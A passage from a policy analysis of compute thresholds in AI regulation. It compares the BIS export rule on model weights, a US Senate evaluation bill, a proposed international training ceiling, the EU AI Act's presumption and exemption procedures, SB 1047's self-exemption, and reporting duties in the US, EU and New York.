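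The second and third rows show a weakness in the exception. It was meant to exempt models weaker than the best published one, but it compared training compute instead of the models themselves. BIS acknowledged that private developers had secret methods for getting more ability from the same compute. A developer with such methods could have exported a model stronger than anything published without a licence, while a competitor whose large training run had gone badly would have needed a licence for a weaker one.

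The last row shows a safeguard that the European Commission's guidelines lack. If more than a tenth of a model's training used unpublished data from a single other model, the compute used to generate that data counted toward the model's total. If the other model was private, the compute used to train it counted too. This would have largely closed the distillation loophole.

The rule's effect also depended on where the recipient was headquartered. It listed 18 countries and territories besides the United States, including Germany, Japan and Taiwan. A company headquartered in one of them could receive the weights without a licence and store them almost anywhere except Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, if the storage site met strict security standards. BIS's explanation at one point applies the presumption of denial to every application, but the legal text, reproduced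 in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), limits it to recipients headquartered outside the listed places. Poland was not on the list, so a Polish company would probably have been refused a licence, while a German company with identical security would not have needed one.

The rule also left much of a developer's business unregulated. An American company could train and sell a covered model in the United States and let foreign customers use it over the internet. Training abroad was more restricted. To get pre-approved access to American chips for their foreign data centres, companies had to agree that, without permission from BIS, they would not train models above the threshold outside the listed places or for companies based outside them.

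Compute was therefore never the sole condition for needing a licence. A model also had to be private, exceed the benchmark figure for compute, and be going to a recipient without an exception. If it met all these conditions, the result was close to automatic, because an official reviewing the application would start from a presumption of refusal whatever the model could do.

### How the export rule ended

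The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters had until 15 May to comply. Two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it had told its staff not to enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that despite the announcement, the rule stayed legally in effect until the department formally rescinded it.

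That took another 18 months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's alert, reports that a new rule removed most of the old one, including the control on model weights, on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) presented the new rule as a way to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. The new rule still has a numerical threshold, but it applies to hardware. Exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to give Chinese companies, among others, more than a set amount of processing power, roughly that of 750 Nvidia H100s.

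Officials never enforced the control on weights, so there is no record of how many licences they would have refused or how many developers would have trained just below 10^26. The episode counts against the argument that automatic rules leave little room for lobbying. Morrison Foerster notes that industry and American allies had protested against the rule before the department gave it up. The protests may not have been the reason, but the rule still came under political pressure after officials had fixed the threshold.

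### Compulsory evaluation with no pass mark

U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* that September. It would set up a Department of Energy testing programme for any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations. The developer would have to take part and, on request, give the department whatever it needed, which could include the code, training data and weights. Nobody could deploy such a system without meeting these duties, and each day of violation would carry a fine of at least $1 million. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chip time for a run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million, which equals ten weeks of fines at the minimum rate.

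This bill uses compute alone to decide which systems it covers, with no revenue test and no exemption for published models, university research or narrow systems. The developer of a harmless weather model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would have to join the programme, and might have to give the government a copy of its most valuable asset. A developer below the threshold would have no duties, however dangerous its model was, because the department could not designate individual models.

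The programme must offer tests to covered developers and give them a report on the risks, but the bill sets no pass mark. A developer that had cooperated fully could release a model that performed terribly in the tests, unless some other law stopped it.

The bill may not require the tests to come before release. Its ban on deployment applies to developers that fail to take part or to provide materials, but the bill neither defines taking part nor sets a deadline for the department's report. On a narrow reading, a company could enrol, answer every request and release its model while testers were still working. The department might reply that a company must wait for the results to count as taking part. In that case, the bill would put a hold on release with no time limit. On either reading, compute alone would put a system into the programme but would not settle whether it could eventually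 be released.

The bill's definition of a covered developer also includes anyone who owns or "substantially modifies" a system above the threshold. A start-up that adapted a very large published model might therefore have the same duties as the company that trained it, even if the adaptation used less than 1% of the original compute. The export rule dealt with that case through its allowance for extra training, but the bill has no similar allowance. A company that kept a finished model for its own use would also have to join the programme, because the duty to take part doesn't depend on release. This matters after the Hugging Face break-in because the models involved were in internal testing at the time.

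The text is harder to apply to a model still in training. A developer is covered once it takes steps to start a training run, but the definition of a covered system refers to one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A court could read the text as applying from the first day of a planned run or only after the run has passed the threshold.

In effect, the bill uses compute as the sole condition for an examination. Within 360 days the department would have to recommend a permanent system to Congress, possibly with licences, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a tracking page for the bill, shows no action since the bill was referred to the Senate's Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. Unless Congress passes it before the session ends in January 2027, the senators will have to introduce it again.

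### A ceiling on training

The strictest proposals would prohibit large training runs. In November 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, published a draft called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, and further training of an existing model above 10^23. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would be legal but monitored. The invented model is 48 times over the limit. People could keep using existing AI systems.

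Scher and colleagues want to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans until it can be done safely. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Neither government trusts the other, so each needs a limit it can check. A government might never accept a rival's assurance that a model passed its safety tests. It might also refuse to let the rival's inspectors test a model with military uses, but letting them count chips would reveal much less.

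Chip counts can also prove that a site is too small to break the limit. The draft would require registration and monitoring for clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s. Sixteen of these chips, each with a peak of about 10^15 operations per second, would need about two years at full speed to reach 10^24:

10^24 / (16 × 10^15) = 6.25 × 10^7 seconds

At the 40% of peak speed assumed for the invented model, it would take about five years. An inspector can work this out without seeing any code or data. A large data centre is harder to check, because it could pass the limit in hours and its owner may say that the chips are only answering users' questions. Inspectors would also need some way to verify what those chips are doing. Counting chips doesn't help with any that the inspectors don't know about.

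A ceiling this low leaves room for training methods to improve. They would have to become 100 times more efficient before 10^24 operations could produce what 10^26 produces today. If efficiency tripled every year, which is Vladimir Nesov's rough guess for 2026, that would take a little over four years. To slow these improvements, the draft would also ban research that would bring superintelligence closer or make violations harder to detect. The compute limit therefore depends on the research ban to stay effective, and the ban is much harder to verify.

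Even this ceiling has exceptions, since the draft would let an international body permit larger training runs in fields it considers safe, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Someone would then have to judge whether a large medical model could also help design a pathogen. The ban would remain automatic for general-purpose models, but developers would have a reason to describe their projects as medical.

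### When an automatic effect is worth its errors

The best argument for letting compute decide is that weights can leave a country in minutes, long before a serious evaluation is finished. If a mistake is irreversible, it makes sense to refuse by default and let the developer argue for release. The invented group of 200 models gave a similar result when the loss from each missed model was very large.

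A pure compute threshold treats two companies the same if they report the same total, but this is fair only if their models also carry similar risks. The Senate bill would treat a weather model like a system that could help someone make a weapon. The export rule treated Polish and German companies differently, so using a compute threshold did not guarantee equal treatment.

The argument for relying on compute because outsiders can check it is strongest between rival states, which have no evaluator they both trust. It is much weaker within one country, where the government can order a developer to hand over a model for testing, as the U.S. Senate bill would do. A domestic law that lets compute alone decide what a developer must or may do therefore needs another justification, such as unreliable evaluations or a shortage of people to run them.

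The main objection is that these laws would now miss many of the most capable models. The Senate bill would not cover the Claude models that Anthropic trained with less than 10^26 operations, and the export rule would have covered them only if enough of their training data came from larger private models. A ceiling of 10^24 operations would cover far more models, but it would also ban a great many harmless projects. No test would exempt those projects, so they could go ahead only if the international body made an exception.

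The export rule and the Senate bill also differ in how their thresholds could change. Under the export rule, the effective threshold could rise when someone published a better model, but the legal text did not let it fall when training became more efficient. This fit the aim of not restricting what anyone could download, but it did not address smaller models becoming more dangerous. The Senate bill lets the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition of a covered system, which could be broader or narrower and need not be based on compute. Congress would have to approve the definition by a joint resolution, which normally needs the president's signature, so replacing an outdated number would be about as hard as passing a new law.

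## How can a model above the line be exempted, or one below it brought in?

Under the Senate bill, the developer of a weather model could not leave the testing programme by proving the model harmless, and officials could not bring in a dangerous model trained with compute below the threshold. The European Union's AI Act allows both corrections, at least on paper. Article 51 defines the class of models with the heaviest duties, and Article 52 sets out how a model enters or leaves it. The European Commission's *Article 51* and *Article 52* pages give the text as it stood on 27 July 2026.

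### What crossing 10^25 presumes

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model counts as one "with systemic risk" if it "has high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. Compute is only evidence for the first condition. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities when its training took more than 10^25 operations.

The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirm that this level will change as models improve. The set of models that meet the definition can therefore change even while the compute threshold stays the same. The invented model from earlier sections, with 4.8 × 10^25 operations, resembles a leading model of 2024. Its developer would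 have a better case for exemption in 2026 than in 2024, although its compute is nearly five times the threshold in both years.

The definition also covers models below the threshold. According to the European Commission, a model joins the class as soon as it has high-impact capabilities. Article 52 appears to require developers to give notice in that case too, but the Commission interprets this duty as applying only when a model crosses a compute threshold. A developer that matched the best models with 8 × 10^24 operations could therefore have all the other duties without having to notify anyone. It might not know that its model is in the class, because the guidelines leave the benchmarks for measuring these capabilities to later rules.

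The European Commission's *Recital 111* page, which gives the Act's own explanation of the threshold, calls it "an initial threshold". "Initial" probably means a starting value, not the initial filter Heim and Koessler want, because the recital also says that the number should change over time. Crossing the threshold leads directly to the presumption.

### Arguing a way out

A developer who notifies the Commission about a model can attach arguments that the model, "exceptionally", does not present systemic risks "due to its specific characteristics". Under the guidelines, the developer can either argue that the model is not among the most advanced, or accept that it is and argue that it poses no systemic risk anyway.

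To show that a model is not among the most advanced, the developer should submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is not finished. The European Commission also strongly advises including anything else that affects what the model can do, such as its design, parameter count, data selection and the tools it will use. Officials weigh this evidence against the compute figure, including how far it exceeds the threshold, so other things being equal, a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 operations is more likely to be exempted than one trained with 2 × 10^26.

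The developer bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, which suggests that showing the model's status is debatable isn't enough. The developer may also have to argue early, since it must notify the Commission once it knows that a model will cross the threshold, which can be before training starts. At that point it can only forecast the model's abilities, and researchers who make such forecasts often disagree.

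A developer cannot use an advanced model's safeguards to argue that the model poses no systemic risk, because the European Commission holds that a model still poses the risks its safeguards are meant to reduce. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens, for example, can help the developer fulfil its duties but cannot exempt the developer from them. This seems right, because if a filter did earn the developer an exemption, these rules would no longer require the developer to keep it.

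Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the developer a draft of the decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. Article 52 sets no deadline. The duties continue in the meantime. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the day the model met the condition. If it accepts them, the duties end when it informs the developer.

After an acceptance, the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, or if it learns that the information it submitted was seriously incomplete or wrong. The Commission can then reverse its decision. It can also designate the model later on other grounds.

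### Bringing in a model below the threshold

Designation works in the opposite direction, and here the Commission has to make the case. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, using the seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Prighter's *Annex XIII* page, from a company that represents AI developers in the EU, and artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduce the list:

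| Annex XIII | What the Commission considers |
|---|---|
| (a) | How many parameters the model has |
| (b) | How good or how large its training data are |
| (c) | Training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time or energy use |
| (d) | The kinds of input and output, such as text, images or "biological sequences" |
| (e) | Benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use |
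| (f) | Its reach in the EU market |
| (g) | "the number of registered end-users" |

The annex gives the criteria no weights, and the recital calls for an "overall assessment". Designation is therefore a standard in Kaplow's sense, while the compute threshold is a rule. But criterion (f) contains a second numerical presumption, that a model has a high impact on the market once its developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union.

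Some of these criteria have little to do with dangerous abilities. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations could come into the class partly because half of Europe's banks depend on it and a failure would affect them all at once. In its FAQ, the European Commission mentions three reasons why a model below the threshold may pose systemic risks, all of which a compute threshold would miss: reach, scalability and scaffolding (software around a model that gives it tools or lets it work through a task in many steps).

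The Commission can start this process on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel needs only a "reason to suspect" a concrete Union-wide risk. It must describe the facts and give its reasons, but it doesn't have to prove the risk. The Commission may then investigate but doesn't have to. Alerts let the Commission learn about small models from people outside the companies that build them.

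In a late July press release, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the European Commission reported that the panel's 60 experts had recently met for the first time. The duties had applied since August 2025.

The duties of a designated model's developer begin when the Commission informs it of the designation. After six months the developer can ask for a reassessment, giving "objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation decision". If the request fails, it can ask again six months after that decision. Because the reasons must be new, the developer has to show that something has changed, not merely that the Commission was wrong.

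Reassessment is also available only for models that the Commission designated under Annex XIII. Article 52 has no equivalent for a model above the threshold whose developer failed to win an exemption or never sought one. Such models are the most likely to become unremarkable with time, but the article provides no way for their developers to reopen the question, even if a model has fallen far behind the frontier two years later.

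### Compute figures for general-purpose status and for modified models

The European Commission's guidelines also use compute to help decide whether a model is general-purpose, which it must be before the 10^25 threshold matters. They treat training compute above 10^23, together with what the model can generate, as a sign that it is general-purpose. The Commission chose 10^23 because developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. A model above 10^23 is still not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and a model below 10^23 is general-purpose if, exceptionally, it can do a wide range of tasks.

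One of the Commission's examples is a model trained with 10^24 operations to turn lyrics into songs. It exceeds the threshold and produces language in the form of singing, but it falls outside the rules if music is all it can do competently. The developer makes this assessment itself, without applying to anyone, so this is the easiest way to avoid the AI Act's duties for powerful models, although the Commission could disagree later.

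The other figure concerns companies that modify someone else's model. The Commission generally treats them as responsible for a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the invented model, that is 1.6 × 10^25 operations. If the company does not know the original training compute and cannot estimate it, the limit for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A company modifying the invented model would therefore have a higher limit if it knew or could estimate the original compute.

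The limit is relative, at a third of the original model's training compute, because the same additional training data takes more compute to process in a larger model. A fixed number would favour companies that modify small models. One weakness of the test is that it measures only the amount of training and ignores its purpose, when even a little fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. The Commission admits that few modifications may reach a third at present, and describes the test as mainly forward-looking.

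### Has anyone used these procedures?

As of December 2026, there is no confirmed case of a developer rebutting the presumption or of the Commission designating a model. Some developers may still have tried to rebut it. Article 52 requires a public list of models with systemic risk but not a list of models the Commission has exempted, so a developer that succeeded might be absent from the list, just like one that had never trained a large model.

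The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July but did not change the procedure. The Commission's online text marks every passage that the regulation changed, and Articles 51 and 52 have no marks. More detailed guidance on designation seems unlikely to come soon. In February, Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) reported on an internal document in which the Commission gave low priority to new rules on the criteria.

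The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the duties on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their extra duties. Before August, a developer that disagreed with the presumption could comply half-heartedly at little risk, but it now has a much stronger reason to contest its status formally.

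More developers may soon seek exemptions. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) expected in April that tens of models would pass 10^25 operations within months. Many of them will not be among the most advanced in the world, so their developers should have good arguments for exemption under the Act's definition. The European Commission can examine those arguments one by one or raise the threshold, which it describes on its website as "currently under review". If it does neither, the status of these models will in practice depend on compute alone.

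### California let developers exempt themselves

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, at first let developers decide whether their own models were exempt. The version of 5 June 2024 (California Legislature, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations that also met a cost test. Before training such a model, a developer could determine, without any official's agreement, that the model qualified for a "limited duty exemption".

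The developer needed "reasonable assurance" that the model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. Hazardous capabilities included making it significantly easier to kill large numbers of people with a biological weapon, or to cause $500 million of damage by attacking critical infrastructure. The assurance had to include a margin for safety and hold even if somebody later modified the model, including experts deliberately trying to bring out a dangerous ability.

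A developer could also claim the exemption if its model would be no more capable in general than a smaller model that obviously lacked hazardous capabilities, or than another exempt model.

An exempt developer had to explain its reasons to a new state office under penalty of perjury, but did not have to secure the model against theft, build a way to shut it down or write a safety protocol. A developer that did not claim the exemption before training had to test the finished model and could qualify then. This is an advantage over Article 52, because the developer could argue from test results.

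The bill also protected a developer who had wrongly claimed an exemption in good faith, provided it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied. It did not protect a developer whose exemption was wrong because it had ignored foreseeable risks. A risk counted as foreseeable if, by the time of release, another developer of a comparable model or a recognised testing body had identified it.

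This test was hard for a careful developer to meet, since nobody can be very sure what a model will be unable to do before it exists, let alone after other people have modified it. Under an earlier version, the developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. The June amendments replaced this with "reasonable assurance" and added that the phrase did not mean full or practical certainty, which suggests that lawmakers feared people would read the old wording as impossible to meet.

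The test was too easy for a careless developer to pass, because the company that would save money from the exemption also decided whether it applied. The rule on foreseeable risks helped only with dangers that someone had already found. A mistaken exemption could also spread, since the shortcut let a second developer rely on it to exempt a model of similar ability.

The civil penalty alone might have been too low to stop companies from wrongly exempting themselves. The June version capped it, for a first violation, at 10% of the cost of the training compute. By Heim and Koessler's estimate, a run of 2 × 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, so the maximum penalty was about $14 million. If the duties cost $10 million, a purely self-interested company would gain by wrongly exempting itself unless it expected at least a 71% chance of paying the full penalty. The threat of a perjury charge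 would also have deterred some executives, and a court could have ordered other remedies.

The California Legislature amended the bill four more times between 20 June and 22 August, and removed the exemption before the bill reached the governor. The final text requires every developer of a covered model to adopt a safety protocol and, from 2026, to hire an independent auditor each year. It contains no explanation for the change. However, it requires only "reasonable care" and security that is "appropriate in light of the risks". A developer could therefore no longer escape the law by showing that its model was harmless, but it could argue that the law required little of it for that reason.

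### One translation model, two procedures

Suppose a company plans to use 2 × 10^26 operations to train a language model that translates between 300 languages. It expects the model to translate as well as any in the world. The model will also summarise documents and hold a conversation, but the company expects it to write poor code and fail most questions in advanced chemistry.

In the EU, if the model could only translate, the company could conclude that it was not general-purpose and that the threshold did not apply. Because it can also summarise and converse, it probably is general-purpose, and its compute is 20 times the threshold. The company notifies the Commission before training and must choose how to argue for an exemption. It could claim that the model is not among the most advanced, but this is risky because the model translates as well as any other, and the definition doesn't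 settle whether one outstanding ability is enough. A better argument is that excellent translation creates no systemic risk when the model is weak at chemistry and programming.

The company has only forecasts to support its argument for exemption, and the size of the training run counts against it. It has to meet all the duties while the Commission decides. Suppose the Commission waits for results from the finished model and accepts the argument ten months after the notice. The duties end that day. A year later, the company trains the model further on a large collection of computer code. It has to notify the Commission again because this is a substantial change in the facts.

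Under the June 2024 version of SB 1047, the company could look for a smaller, obviously harmless model that was at least as capable in general as the one it planned to train. It may not find one, since a run of this size will probably produce a model better than earlier ones. Without such a model, the company would need reasonable assurance that nobody could give its own model a hazardous capability through later training, such as fine-tuning on chemistry papers. An honest company might decide that it could not have this assurance before training. It would then comply with the duties, test the finished model and perhaps claim the exemption after that.

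A less careful company with the same plans could sign the certificate on the first day and train without extra security. If tests later showed that the model was good at chemistry, the company could report the error and stop using the model, but someone might already have stolen the parameters by then.

| Design choice | EU AI Act | SB 1047, version of June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The Commission | The developer |
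| Who has to prove what? | The developer must rebut the presumption | The developer must state its reasons; the attorney general would have to challenge them in court |
| How strong must the proof be? | It must manifestly call the presumption into question | Reasonable assurance, with a margin for safety |
| What applies in the meantime? | All the duties | Nothing is pending once the developer certifies |
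| Can the exemption end? | Yes, after new facts, false information or a designation | Yes, if it was unreasonable or the developer discovers an error |

### When is an off-ramp worth using?

An off-ramp can look generous in a statute and still be useless. Whether a developer of a harmless model will use it depends on the chance of success, the cost of the case and the time it takes. If the duties apply until the decision, a case is worth bringing when:

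chance of success × monthly cost of duties × months left after the decision > cost of the case

Suppose the needless duties cost $500,000 a month for 20 months, which gives the $10 million assumed in earlier examples. A case for exemption costs $1 million and has a 20% chance of success. If the regulator decides within six months, 14 months remain and the expected saving is $1.4 million, so the case is worth bringing. If the regulator takes a year, the expected saving falls to $800,000, which is less than the case costs, so the delay alone makes it not worth bringing. Models often have short commercial lives, so the lack of a deadline in Article 52 could matter more than the strictness of its test.

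Suspending the duties during the case would solve this problem but create a worse one by encouraging developers of dangerous models to apply. Even a developer with no chance of winning could spend $1 million on legal costs to save $3 million over six months. A better solution is to suspend only the duties that can wait, keep urgent ones such as security in force, and set a deadline for the decision.

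The required strength of proof should depend on what a mistake costs. In the invented group of 200 models, a model above the threshold had a 20% chance of being dangerous. If missing a dangerous model is nine times as bad as regulating a harmless one, the regulator should exempt a model once that chance falls below 10%. The developer then needs evidence that is at least 2.25 times as likely to appear for a harmless model as for a dangerous one:

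(90 / 10) / (80 / 20) = 2.25

If missing a dangerous model is 99 times as bad, the chance that the model is dangerous has to fall below 1%, and the figure rises to about 25. The evaluation in the example clears 90% of harmless models and 10% of dangerous ones, so a harmless model is nine times as likely to pass as a dangerous one. One pass would therefore be more than enough to meet the lower standard but would fall far short of the higher one. Passing a second, similar test might add little, since both could share the same errors.

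When this evidence is missing, the side with the burden of proof loses. Placing the burden on the developer makes sense because the developer already has the model, the data and the test results, which a regulator would need to obtain before it could prove danger. But the burden is reasonable only if the developer can meet it. The finished model can't be tested before training, so if developers can apply for an exemption only at that stage, the regulator will reject many harmless models. Allowing a second application after training, as SB 1047 did, takes the regulator some time but removes most of this unfairness.

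Letting developers decide for themselves whether a model is regulated avoids the wait for a regulator's decision. This works best where a wrong decision does little harm and is easy to discover, as with the song generator, which anybody can try. Dangerous abilities are harder for outsiders to see, so an auditor or regulator needs to check the developer's judgement in those cases.

A regulator that can withdraw exemptions can grant them on weaker evidence, provided that withdrawal would still have a practical effect. If customers use a model through its developer's website, the developer can restrict it the same day. Once the developer has published the model's parameters, withdrawal has little practical effect, so the regulator should require stronger evidence before exempting a model whose developer intends to publish them.

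## What does it cost to require only a notice or a registration?

An exemption from the AI Act is worth arguing for because crossing the European threshold brings so many duties. If a developer only had to notify the state, wrongly covering a harmless model would waste some paperwork, not the $10 million in needless duties assumed in earlier examples. A notice is therefore the easiest use of a compute threshold to defend, provided the burden is small. The burden depends on what the notice contains, when it is due and who might see it, and governments have made quite different choices.

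### The American reporting duty

Executive Order 14110, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), required companies to report "on an ongoing basis" but set no timetable. Companies had to describe their training plans and security and say who owned and held the model's parameters. Until the government had written guidance on red-teaming, they also had to share the results of any tests of whether the model could help a non-state group obtain biological weapons, find and exploit flaws in software, use software to influence real or virtual events, or copy itself.

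BIS, which later wrote the export rule, sent companies a compulsory survey in January 2024. In September it proposed a regular procedure in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Each quarter, a company would email BIS if it was training a model with more than 10^26 operations or planned to within six months. BIS would reply with questions on the topics in the order. The company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an incomplete filing and seven days to clarify an answer. A company that stopped such work would have to confirm for seven consecutive quarters that it had nothing to report.

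The six-month outlook would often have given BIS early warning. A company that decided in March to start training in August would report the run on 15 April. But if a company planned and started a run on 16 April, it would first report it in the notice due on 15 July, when a three-month run would be almost over. The detailed answers could take another month.

BIS could then have asked for more information. The proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, which also lets officials inspect a company's records and premises and take sworn testimony. But the proposal would not have let BIS delay a training run or order safeguards. Failing to report could have brought a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison, according to Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024). President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the Commerce Department never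 finalised the rule, which AGORA (2024) lists as a proposal.

### The European notice

In the EU, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. Since companies have to allocate chips in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total training compute before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two weeks begin then.

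If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer has to keep tracking the total during training and for the rest of the model's life. Suppose a company releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations and a year later plans another 2 × 10^24 operations of training. The total will be 1.1 × 10^25, so the company must send the notice within two weeks of making that plan, even though customers have been using the model for a year.

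The notice can be short. It gives the compute estimate to two significant figures and explains how the developer reached it, including any approximations. The Commission can use this estimate to learn how large a model will be before training starts.

The AI Office can do far more with a notice than BIS could have. Since August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, get access to a model for evaluation and require measures to reduce the model's risks. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. If a developer doesn't give notice, the Commission can designate the model anyway and fine the developer for the failure. Hiding a model doesn't postpone the extra duties, because they count from the day it met the legal condition.

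### New York's filing

New York's RAISE Act requires a filing about the company. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the alert says, so no company has had to file yet. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has a separate section on disclosure by large frontier developers, defined as companies that meet both a revenue test and a compute test.

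A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will publish a list of the companies that have filed, without their contact details. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (Public.Law), a company that doesn't file, or doesn't correct false information, faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day plus any assessments it owes. The office has to give notice and hold a hearing first.

The office learns from the filing which companies it supervises and how to reach them. The duty depends on a company's status, so the filing date need not be tied to the start of a training run. The list is probably most useful for enforcing the Act's other duties, on transparency and reporting, since officials can check whose documents are missing. The office can also write its own rules.

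### Staff time and the difficulty of counting

BIS estimated that its rule would take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year. It thought zero to 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and computing clusters. The table shows the cost of those hours, at an assumed $150 each, next to the $70 million of chip time that Heim and Koessler estimated for a training run of 10^26 operations.

| Companies sharing the 5,000 hours | Hours each per year | Cost each per year | Share of one training run |
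|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 333 | $50,000 | 0.07% |
| 5 | 1,000 | $150,000 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 5,000 | $750,000 | 1.1% |

The estimate may be too low, because it comes from the agency that wanted the information and good lawyers charge much more than $150 an hour. But even if the true cost were ten times higher, each of 15 companies would pay less than 1% of the price of one training run.

Writing for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, Chaudhry (2024) asked BIS in *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* to expand the quarterly reports so that they gave a truer picture of red-teaming and safety practices. Longer reports would be more useful, but they would cost each company more in staff time.

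Estimating compute can be harder than filling in the form, because modern training has several stages. When developers generate private synthetic data, the European Commission wants them to include the compute used for data they discard. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100. If it builds a model by merging the parameters of other models, it also counts the compute used to train them. It can leave out reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, and calculations that the computer repeats only to save memory.

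A submission on the European rules in the German Bundestag's lobby register calls it "technically infeasible" to isolate the compute behind the synthetic part of a dataset. It argues that an entire synthetic dataset is unlikely to end up in the final training data. Counting the compute used to generate discarded samples partly solves this, because the developer doesn't have to trace which samples were kept. The developer still has to know which data-generation jobs belonged to which model, which may be difficult if several teams share a dataset.

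These details can decide a close case. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9.5 × 10^24 operations. It also uses another model, with 40 billion parameters, to generate 10 trillion tokens of private training text, and keeps a tenth of them. At two operations per parameter for each token, that takes:

2 × (4 × 10^10) × (10^13) = 8 × 10^23 FLOP

The total is 1.03 × 10^25, just above the European threshold. If the developer counted only the text it kept, the total would be 9.6 × 10^24, just below it.

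Much of the apparent cost of a notice comes from the duties attached to it. Under a law that required only a notice, a developer unsure whether its training compute crossed the threshold could file one to be safe, and an unnecessary notice would take a few hours. In the EU, the developer's compute estimate determines whether it starts out with all the duties for models with systemic risk, so it has a reason to pay for careful accounting.

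### What a leak could cost

A leaked figure for a model's total training compute would help rivals, who could compare it with what the model can do. A company that learns a competitor matched its best model with a third of the compute knows that more efficient methods exist and are worth looking for. Training plans for the next six months may be even more useful to rivals, since they suggest when a new model will come out. A description of how a company protects its model's parameters would help someone trying to steal them.

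A small chance of a leak can easily cost a developer more than the paperwork. Suppose, with invented figures, that a leak would cost $50 million and that filing reports adds a 1% chance of one each year. The expected loss is $500,000 a year, ten times the staff cost of reporting for each of 15 companies.

BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public for advice on how to store it. The Defense Production Act prohibits officials from publishing it unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence. In the EU, developers have to file through the EU SEND platform, which is meant to keep documents confidential, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission must also protect trade secrets when it publishes its list of models with systemic risk. But confidentiality rules don't stop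 hackers, and an archive of every leading developer's plans is a more attractive target than any one company's files.

Governments can reduce this risk by collecting less. If the only purpose is to find out who is training very large models, developers need only report "above 10^26". The Commission has a reason to want the actual number, because it considers how far a model exceeds the threshold when a developer seeks an exemption. Even New York's list, which gives only names, will reveal that each company on it has reached the compute threshold. That may matter much more to a company that had kept its first large model secret than to a famous developer.

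### Can a register become a licence?

Developers may also fear that a register will lead to a licence. A government could first ask for a notice, later require it 30 days before training, and then give officials the power to object during that period. Developers would then need permission to train, even if the law still called the document a notice. MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) already describes New York's amendment as adding "registration requirements", but a registration becomes a licence only if officials can refuse or withdraw it.

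Lawmakers can guard against this by making a notice effective as soon as the developer files it, forbidding officials to reject a complete one, and listing the purposes for which the government may use the information. The Defense Production Act's confidentiality rule is not enough, because it restricts what officials publish but not how they use the reports. BIS had broad uses in mind. For example, it wanted to be ready to ensure that American models were available to the defence industry, which some developers might dislike as much as having to get a licence.

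The fear has some basis in BIS's record. Four months after proposing the reporting rule, the agency required a licence to export the parameters of certain models above the same figure, 10^26. But BIS used separate export-control powers and did not need the reports, so limiting their use would not have prevented the licence requirement. Such limits can stop officials from gradually turning a filing into an approval, but not a later legislature, or an agency with other powers, from openly creating a licence. A register would make that easier because officials would already know whom to license.

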